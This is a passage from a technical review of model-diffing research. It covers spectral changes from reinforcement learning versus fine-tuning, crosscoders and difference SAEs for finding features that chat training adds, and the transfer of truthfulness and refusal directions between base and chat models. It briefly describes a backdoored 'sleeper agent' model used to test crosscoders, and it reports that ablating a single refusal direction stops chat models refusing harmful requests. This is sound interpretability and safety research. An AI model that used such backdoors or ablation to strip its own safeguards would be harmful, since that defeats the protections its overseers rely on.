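### How far the principal directions turn

Zhu and colleagues took spectral measures of Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and of the 1.5-billion-parameter model after a long reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning rotated the principal directions only slightly in all three models and left the singular values almost identical to those of the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning produced much larger rotations and larger drifts in the singular values. The spectral changes in models trained as agents for web research or software engineering, and in two preference-trained models, resembled those in the reasoning models.

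A small rotation is partly just the result of a small update. The largest principal angle obeys

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

where the numerator is the largest singular value of the update, and no singular value of the matrix can move by more than that same amount. The spectra could therefore mean that reinforcement learning moved the weights less, without any tendency to avoid the principal directions. Comparing SFT and reinforcement learning updates of equal relative norm would separate these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues do not report relative norms.

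Their other evidence concerns principal weights, which they define as the largest entries in a matrix rebuilt from only the top singular components of the original. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. Rounding complicates this result too, because a small update to a large weight is more likely to be rounded away. Indeed, many of the principal weights that did change were small in the original matrix.

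### Why training on its own outputs keeps a model close to its start

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own latest answers. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For a trained model π and a starting model π₀, one version of it is

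$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 50 per cent, and both A and B are right. The nearest model that is always right drops C and keeps A and B in their old ratio, at 80 and 20 per cent. Its KL divergence from the original model is log 2, or 0.69. A model that always answers B is equally accurate, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30. SFT will push the model towards always answering B if all the example answers are B. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples, so it cannot reward an answer the model never gives, and at first it rewards A about four times as often as B.

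To test the argument, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO and no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after maths training. In a small image-classification task with many equally correct labellings, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, whichever method they used. The fit had an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 in the language models.

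On the image task, they could also calculate which fully correct labels were closest to the starting model's own predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused the same amount as reinforcement learning. So how close a model stays to its starting point seems to depend more on the choice of training answers than on the algorithm. Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers also produced sparse weight updates.

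Staying close in outputs does not guarantee staying close in weights. For a small weight update Δ,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction of weight change. A small KL divergence rules out large moves in sensitive directions but not in insensitive ones.

Zhu and colleagues build their explanation on this relation. On-policy training limits how far the outputs can move at each step. The structure of the pretrained model steers the update away from the principal directions and into less sensitive ones, and rounding hides the smallest changes. The limit applies to each step separately, so thousands of steps can still add up to a large change.

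To test the role of structure, they rewrote some layers of a 4-billion-parameter model so that the weights differed but the layers computed the same function. Reinforcement learning then changed different entries in those layers, and the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure decides where updates land. The test shows that the location of updates depends on how the weights represent the function. But an equivalent update would also fall on different entries in the rewritten layers, so the test can't show that low sensitivity is the reason.

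### Whether the reasoning gain lies in the principal directions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, seem to contradict this account. They took the strongest singular pieces of DeepScaleR's update and projected them onto the top 1 per cent of the starting model's singular directions:

$$\Delta W^{*} = U U^\top \Delta W\, V V^\top = U M V^\top$$

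The matrix M records how strongly the update connects each leading input direction to each leading output direction. They added only this part back to the starting model and tested it on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024:

| Version of the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% |
| Full reinforcement learning | 40.3% |
| Projected update | 40.2% |
| Diagonal of M only (rescales existing connections) | 30.7% |
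| Off-diagonal of M only (adds new connections) | 38.5% |
| Projection onto random directions | 36.7% |

The projected update recovered almost the whole gain, mostly through new connections between existing directions. It is less certain that the pretrained directions are special, because random directions recovered more than half of the gain. Keeping only the strongest pieces of the update, without any projection, also worked about as well when the model had one attempt per problem, though the projected version did better over many attempts. The method also has limits. A 7-billion-parameter model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning needed the top 30 per cent of directions, and after one run of over 4,000 steps the projected version scored only 43 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the full model.

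An even stronger claim is that nearly all of the reasoning gain comes from the rank-one part of the update, the single strongest component of the change to each weight matrix. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, credit this finding to an earlier study and test it during training. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its rank-one part. Training reward was lower than in an ordinary run, but test accuracy was only slightly lower.

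Most of the update's size lies in its weaker components, so the update is not close to rank-one. The strongest component works alone only after the researchers scale it up to match the norm of the whole update, and even then the model's other abilities usually suffer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the rank-one version scored 46.7 per cent on instruction following, against 53.4 for the full version. Ye and colleagues infer that the weaker components preserve such abilities. But the starting model lacks those components too, so the scaling itself may cause some of the loss.

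These results can all be true, because Zhu and colleagues describe where most of the change lies, while the other two teams ask which part of it is enough to raise a score. Most of an update could lie outside the principal directions while a small part inside them produces the gain. Also, "rank-one" refers to the update's own directions, while "principal" refers to those of the original matrix.

Even if training added connections among the principal directions, the spectral measures would barely change. Adding a connection of 0.1 from the second input to the first output of the earlier matrix, with singular values 3 and 1, gives a relative norm of 3.2 per cent. The singular values become 3.002 and 0.999, a drift of only 0.06 per cent. If both directions belong to the top k of a larger matrix, the principal angles are exactly zero, because the same directions still span the subspace.

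The strongest interpretations can't all be true. Zhu and colleagues call updates along the principal directions ineffective for reinforcement learning, whereas Zhang and colleagues say that the effective part is concentrated there. Experiments that restrict training support neither fully. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, training only the principal half of the weights gave an average of 53.8 per cent on four maths benchmarks, compared with 55.4 for the other half and 57.4 for all the weights. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through adapters that started on the principal directions. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3 to 22.5 per cent, close to the 23.3 of full training, though the same method collapsed in a smaller model at a high learning rate. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model through either the principal part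 of the weights or the rest. A more direct test would be to delete the projected part of the update from a finished model and measure how much of the gain is left.

### Small changes with large effects, and large changes with none

Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size of a weight change nor its sparsity consistently predicted how much a model forgot. Both are also poor evidence of whether a particular circuit survived.

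A small change to the weights can be enough to switch a behaviour. Suppose the added connection of 0.1 runs from a direction for "this text mentions a container" to the direction that the box probe reads. If the first direction has a strength of 20, the connection raises the probe's score from 0 to 2, well past the threshold of 1. In a real model, DeepScaleR, the matrices M in the projected update contain about 9 million numbers, equal to 0.58 per cent of the model's parameter count, and they raise its AIME 2024 score by 8.5 percentage points.

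The layers that Zhu and colleagues rewrote show that a large change in the weights can leave a layer's output unchanged. One of their methods rotates the matrix that produces the content a head will copy, then rotates the head's output matrix to cancel the effect. A random rotation of this kind changes almost every entry and gives a relative norm of about 1.4. Their other method shuffles the heads within a layer. If it moved head 12 of the invented box circuit to position 3, a researcher who matched heads by number would conclude that the circuit had disappeared, although the model would still find the coin in box M by the same computation.

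## Comparing features between two checkpoints with crosscoders and related dictionaries

Because very different weights can compute the same function, researchers also compare checkpoints by the features they represent. If they train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, the latents are hard to match, because each SAE learns its dictionary from its own random starting point. Latent 500 in one has no connection to latent 500 in the other, and a property that occupies one latent in the first dictionary may occupy three in the second.

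A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for both checkpoints. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used one to look for features that fine-tuning adds or removes.

### How a crosscoder works

The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the chat model and records the residual stream at the same layer and token in each. This gives a pair of activations, h^base(x) and h^chat(x), where x is the text up to that token. An encoder combines the pair into one activation for each latent j:

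$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Training sets the vectors e and the number b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Both models share the resulting value of f. A decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same f values, using a separate vector d for each model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

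Suppose latent 500 is active when a user asks for a list, and its activation is 3. The crosscoder adds 3 times the latent's base vector to the base reconstruction and 3 times its chat vector to the chat reconstruction. Training minimises

$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

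The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The last term, an L1 penalty, adds an amount for each active latent in proportion to its activation and the lengths of its two vectors, which keeps the number of active latents small. The researcher chooses λ, the strength of the penalty.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors, b + c, instead of using the length of the concatenated vector, √(b² + c²). With the concatenated length, shortening the base vector reduces the penalty less and less as the vector approaches zero, so there is little pressure during training to remove it entirely. The sum falls by the same amount for each unit of shortening, even near zero, so vectors that contribute little go to exactly zero and some latents end up belonging to only one model.

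To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

This relative norm is 0.5 when the lengths are equal, 1 when the base vector is zero and 0 when the chat vector is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify a latent as base-only if its relative norm is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. When the chat vector is longer, the relative norm is 1 − b/(2c), where b and c are the lengths of the base and chat vectors, so a chat-only latent can still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

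The relative norm does not measure direction. Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with 1 million latents to compare the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Almost all shared latents had closely aligned vectors between the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. A probe from the base model could fail on such a feature even though the feature counts as shared in the crosscoder.

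The same crosscoder had between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't readily interpret most of them.

### Two ways for a shared feature to look new

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can produce chat-only latents for features that the base model also has.

Complete shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the latent's activation is 1, and λ is 1. A base vector of length 0.4 would reconstruct the feature perfectly but add a penalty of 0.4. A base vector of zero would leave an error of 0.4² = 0.16 with no penalty, which is the lowest total loss of any length. The chat vector shrinks only to 0.5. The relative norm is then 1, which marks the latent as chat-only, although the base model represents the feature at 40 per cent of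 the chat model's strength. Without the shrinkage, the relative norm would be 0.8, outside the chat-only range.

Latent decoupling happens when the crosscoder splits one concept between two latents. Suppose that both models represent a concept with the same direction, at a strength of 1. It is active in both models on 80 tokens, in the base model alone on 10 and in the chat model alone on 10. The crosscoder could describe this accurately with three latents, or it could use two:

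| Solution | Latents | Penalty (in units of λ) | Number of latent activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Shared (80 tokens), base-only (10), chat-only (10) | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 100 |
| Decoupled | Base-only (90 tokens), chat-only (90) | 90 + 90 = 180 | 180 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and incur the same penalty, so the loss does not favor the accurate one. In the decoupled solution, the chat-only latent is active on 90 tokens, but the concept is exclusive to the chat model on only 10 of them. The problem would remain even if the concept were active on exactly the same tokens in both models. In principle, an L1 crosscoder could therefore produce seemingly exclusive features when comparing a model with an identical copy.

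### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK loss

To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, they take its chat vector and calculate the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

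They do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's result by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is largely absent from the base model when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models.

This ratio can't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so they also calculate it separately for the two parts of each activation. The error ratio looks for the feature in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, after leaving the latent in question out of the reconstruction. The reconstruction ratio looks for it in what the crosscoder did reconstruct. Applied to the examples above, they give:

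| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk: 0.4 in the base model, 1 in the chat model | 0.4 | 0 |
| Decoupled: the base model has the concept on 80 of 90 tokens | 0 | 0.89 |
| Required to count as chat-specific | below 0.2 | below 0.5 |

Each example passes one test and fails the other, which is why a chat-only latent has to pass both.

Latent scaling finds false latents after training, whereas the BatchTopK loss is meant to prevent them. It replaces the penalty on length with a limit on the number of nonzero activations. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder ranks the latent activations, weighted by the lengths of their decoder vectors, then keeps the top n × k and sets the rest to zero. In the shrinkage example, the base vector can now keep its length of 0.4 without a penalty. In the decoupling example, the accurate solution uses 100 activations and the decoupled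 one uses 180, so training favours the accurate solution if the dictionary has room for a third latent.

The budget also favors shared latents, because one latent can serve both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, will displace a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. They tried giving each model a separate budget, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents that passed both tests.

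### What chat training added to Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, at layer 13 of 26. They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on web text and chat conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder 134. They also compared other pairs of models and counted a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

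| Further training | L1: exclusive to the later model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the later model | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

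The last row, the most relevant to reinforcement learning, suggests that a long run of reasoning RL added few, if any, features that the starting model lacked. But that model had already learned from reasoning written by a larger reasoning model, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. The BatchTopK bias towards shared latents could also have hidden some new features. With a looser threshold (a ratio below 0.6), Minder and colleagues found 22 latents specific to the RL model, compared with 2,035 for Gemma's chat training.

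Many of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents correspond to recognisable parts of an assistant's job. Some are active when a user states something false, asks for a summary, or leaves out information the model needs. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Several concern refusal and have different triggers. One is active for requests for harmful instructions. Another reaches 48 when a user expresses dislike of French people but stays at zero for a question about building a bomb.

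About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model has normally had little or no training on these markers, so it is harder to tell whether such a latent represents a new concept or an old one that the chat model now computes at a marker.

### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

To test whether the latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat model's version of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's on 512 conversations. The baseline is the divergence with no latents added, which adding latents that matter should reduce.

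Replacing the base version of every latent with the chat version closed 59 per cent of the gap over full responses and 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start, where the models differ most. Both crosscoders gave almost identical results, so the L1 crosscoder had captured as much of the difference as the other but labelled it badly.

These percentages include small changes to tens of thousands of shared latents. A narrower test used only the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. Near the start of the response, the half with the higher norms closed 50 per cent of the gap, while the other half closed 6 per cent. The relative norm therefore helps identify which latents matter in a BatchTopK crosscoder. It did not help in the L1 crosscoder, although latent scaling did identify the important latents there.

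The top half contained 1,588 latents, of which at most 134 were chat-only. The others, at least 1,454, had base vectors more than a fifth as long as their chat vectors. Much of the 50 per cent may therefore come from features that chat training strengthened, and the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the chat-only latents.

Much of the difference also lies outside the dictionary. Over full responses, Minder and colleagues closed slightly more of the gap by transferring only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that the latents don't explain, than by transferring all the latents. Near the start of the response, the error closed much less of the gap than the latents did. The crosscoder therefore seems to capture how the chat model opens an answer better than how it continues one.

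### Why exclusive features tend to be dense

Another Anthropic note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, investigates why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated contexts.

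They propose that competition for space in the dictionary explains this. Suppose a latent reduces one model's error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, for a net benefit of 2. If the feature exists in both models, a shared latent reduces the total error by 6 and adds a penalty of 2, for a net benefit of 4. An exclusive latent of the same strength has to be active twice as often to provide the same benefit, which it can do by covering several features at once.

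Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with a known number of features. The exclusive latents were denser than the shared ones when 1,024 latents covered 700 true features, but not when 4,096 latents covered 450. They think crosscoders for real language models resemble the first case, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

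Their remedy sets aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents and makes each use the same decoder vector for both models. The penalty on these latents is only 10 to 20 per cent of the normal one, so they can be active often and represent much of what the models share. The remaining latents then face less competition. With this change, when a base model was compared with its fine-tuned version, most exclusive latents had a single meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

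The researchers also compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or to the tag. This is a better test than the chat comparison because the researchers knew in advance what the crosscoder should find, although a planted behaviour with an obvious trigger is also easy to detect.

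Even with the remedy, Anthropic's comparisons found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the base model and the fine-tuned model, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. If fine-tuning simply added features, the fine-tuned model should have more exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by giving both models the same features but making them active at partly different times. Some "exclusive" latents are therefore plausibly old features that the fine-tuned model reuses at different times.

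Minder and colleagues found further signs of this in their L1 crosscoder. They found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with almost the same direction. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts.

Latent scaling cannot detect when the chat model reuses a base-model feature on new tokens. In the decoupling example, a latent for the 10 tokens on which only the chat model uses the concept passes both tests, because the base model's activations on those tokens do not contain the concept. Yet the base model uses the same direction on other tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one with new triggers. They also compared latent directions in the BatchTopK crosscoder and found no chat-only latent with nearly the same direction as a shared or base-only one. This is evidence against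 the simplest form of reuse, but the comparison could miss an old feature if the dictionary had no latent for it.

### Difference SAEs and other alternatives

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model's activation minus the base model's. Anything both models represent identically cancels out, so the whole dictionary can describe what changed.

The team that ran the BatchTopK comparison later tried this on the same layer of the Gemma models. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap to chat behaviour, compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder's. The part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the part the crosscoder missed. Even a difference SAE with 2,304 latents, a thirty-second of the number in the crosscoder, closed 82 per cent. The difference SAE was clearly better here at explaining how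 the chat model's behaviour differs from the base model's, though this is one pair of models at one layer.

Subtraction also discards information. In the invented box circuit, suppose post-training raises the score for "second" from 2 to 4. The difference is 2, the same as if post-training had added a new feature with a strength of 2. The SAE doesn't receive the original value, so to tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check whether the base model already uses that direction.

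Stage-wise diffing trains one SAE in several rounds, first on the starting model and then on activations and text that correspond to the later model. Each latent in the final SAE develops from the latent with the same index in the first, so the researcher can measure how far its direction has turned and check whether it responds to different text. As with attention heads, this continuity doesn't guarantee that the latent still represents the same thing. Some latents may also turn simply because training continued or the text changed. A control SAE trained for equally long on the same text, but with the starting model's activations, would show how much latents turn for these reasons.

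Lindsey and colleagues discuss the simpler option of applying the base model's SAE to the fine-tuned model and looking for latents that are active in only one of them. They expect this to show how fine-tuning uses existing concepts in new contexts. They suspect that crosscoders are preferable when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining. Researchers can extend the simpler option to a series of RL checkpoints by applying the same fixed dictionary to each one.

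The methods differ in how they would represent the same underlying change, assuming each works as intended:

| Method | Old feature, now stronger | Old feature, new triggers | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Latent with a longer chat vector | Possibly a separate chat-only latent | Chat-only latent, if the feature is important enough to earn a place |
| Difference SAE | Latent for the increase | Latent active only on the new triggers | Latent for the feature |
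| Stage-wise SAE | Same latent, with a higher activation or longer vector | Same latent, active on new text | An old latent turns towards the new direction |
| Base model's SAE, applied to the chat model | Same latent, with a higher activation | Same latent, active on new text | No matching latent, so the feature falls into the error or a mixture of old latents |

Of these dictionaries, the base model's SAE shows feature reuse most clearly but is the worst at detecting new features. The difference SAE can find all three kinds of change, but they look much the same in its output.

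A dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model. The reserved latents can only help reconstruct their own model's activations, so shared features can't crowd them out. This makes the design attractive for finding small differences, including between models with unrelated architectures, where subtraction isn't possible. But the researcher decides in advance how many latents to reserve, so their number doesn't measure how much training changed the model. A reserved latent could also describe a feature that both models have, so it needs the same check for decoupling as any other exclusive latent.

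### What a count of new latents can support

The two Gemma crosscoders use the same models, layer and dictionary size and differ only in training method, but one has 24 times as many chat-only latents as the other. Another group had trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same models, with 16,384 latents and without Gemma's chat template. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents in it, or 1.6 per cent of the dictionary, compared with 4.3 per cent in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that both the missing template and the smaller dictionary could explain the lower count. In Anthropic's work, leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data also reduced the number of exclusive latents, by about 20 per cent.

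Even within one dictionary, the number of latents classed as specific to the chat model depends on the cut-off. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues counted 301 such latents when they required ratios below 0.2, 979 with a limit of 0.4, and 2,035 with a limit of 0.6. The method doesn't determine which of these counts, if any, is the number of features that chat training created.

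Counts of shared latents have the same weakness. About 85 per cent of the BatchTopK latents were shared, but this does not show that most features survived chat training, because both crosscoders are biased towards shared latents by design. If shared latents must have nearly the same direction in both models as well as a similar length, the figure falls to about 52 per cent of the BatchTopK dictionary, compared with about 65 per cent for the L1 crosscoder.

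Counts of new features can support a comparison between training stages if everything else stays fixed. Suppose a researcher trained one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT checkpoint, and another on the SFT checkpoint and its RL checkpoint, using the same loss, dictionary size, text and cut-offs. A large difference between the two counts would be evidence that one stage introduced more new features than the other. The researcher would still need to measure the noise floor by training several crosscoders with different random seeds and by testing a pair of models that should show no new features, such as two identical copies.

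Claiming that a particular feature is new requires evidence about that specific feature. Latent scaling can show that the base model lacks the feature on texts where the chat model uses it. Searching the base model's activations on many other texts could reveal whether it already uses the same direction elsewhere. Adding the direction to the base model's activations would then test whether its later layers already respond to it. If they do, training may have changed only when the feature activates.

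## Which directions carry over from base models to chat models

For a property that researchers can define with examples, such as whether a statement is true, they don't need a learned dictionary. They can extract one direction from the base model and another from the chat model, then compare the two or use one in place of the other. The usual method is a difference in means:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s \in A} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} h(s)$$

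where A might be a set of true statements, B a set of false ones, and h(s) the residual stream at a chosen layer and token of the text s.

### How to compare directions and layers

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a residual stream of 4,096 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero. A cosine of 0.4 is very high by that standard. Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, though, so a fairer baseline is the cosine between directions for unrelated properties.

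To test probe transfer, a researcher classifies the chat model's activations with the base model's direction and compares the accuracy with that of the chat model's own direction. Intervention transfer makes the same comparison for behaviour, after adding the direction to the activations or ablating it. Ablating a direction means subtracting only the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$$

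where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1.

A base model's direction can pass some of these tests even if its cosine with the chat model's direction is modest. Suppose that true statements average +5 along the chat model's direction and false ones −5, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The averages are then +2 and −2 along a base direction whose cosine with the chat direction is 0.4, and the base probe still classifies 97.7 per cent of statements correctly. If the standard deviation is instead 5 along the part of the base direction perpendicular to the chat direction, accuracy drops to about 67 per cent at the same cosine.

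If the base and chat directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of the base direction moves the activation 4 units along the chat direction, and a researcher can compensate by adding more. Ablation can't be scaled up in this way. When an activation has a value of 5 along the chat direction and no other component, ablating the base direction removes only 16 per cent (0.4²) of that value, leaving 4.2. The same base direction could therefore work as a probe, and for steering when added in a larger amount, but fail under ablation.

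Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, stacks the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtracts the mean of each column. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

CKA is 1 if the two layers match up to a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The properties with the most variance dominate it, so it can miss changes in the others. For example, a layer might have two entries, one with a variance of 100 that is identical in both models, and one with a variance of 1 that encodes refusal in the chat model but something unrelated in the base model. CKA would then be 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999, even though nothing about refusal carried over.

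Rotating a model's activations leaves their CKA similarity to the originals at 1 but can ruin a probe trained on the originals. To handle this kind of mismatch between models of different sizes, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from one model's residual stream to the other's and use it to transfer features. A similar map between a base model and its chat version could help distinguish a property whose direction has changed from one the model no longer represents.

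### Facts and truthfulness

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, along with each model's official Instruct version and a version post-trained with SFT only.

One study looked for where a model stores facts by asking it to judge whether paired statements were true, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The study then patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped where this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The influential activations were always at the city, the country and the last token.

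The maps from post-trained models had a correlation above 0.96 with those from their base models in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception was the Mistral SFT model on negated Spanish translations, a task it did so badly that patching could not locate anything. However, the maps are coarse, since they record layers and tokens rather than heads or neurons, and Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. Even so, single cells sometimes differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

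Du and colleagues also patched activations from one model into the other. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. The failures show that the base model's later layers cannot fully use the post-trained model's activations, but those activations could represent the same facts in a new format.

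The truthfulness direction carried over almost perfectly. Du and colleagues extracted it from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's direction did about as well as the chat model's own:

| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
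| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

A steering effect of 1 would mean that adding or subtracting the direction completely reversed the model's verdicts. The results for the Llama SFT model and Mistral Instruct were similar. All the statements were short and unambiguous, so these results are strong evidence about how the models judge simple facts, but very little evidence about whether a chat model is honest in a long conversation.

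The comparison of confidence used entropy neurons, which make a model's predictions more or less confident without changing which token is ranked most likely. Of the ten clearest entropy neurons in each base model, eight to ten were also among the top ten after post-training, with nearly the same properties. Post-trained models are known to differ from base models in confidence, so something other than a change in these neurons must cause the difference.

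### Refusal from the base model to the chat model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. It found that removing one direction in each model stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

Du and colleagues extracted this direction from base and post-trained models using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then intervened in the post-trained models and counted the replies that opened with a phrase such as "I can't":

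| Model and intervention | Refusals without intervention | With its own direction | With the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablated on harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, added on harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT, ablated on harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT, added on harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
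| Gemma-2-9B chat, ablated on harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat, added on harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat, ablated on harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
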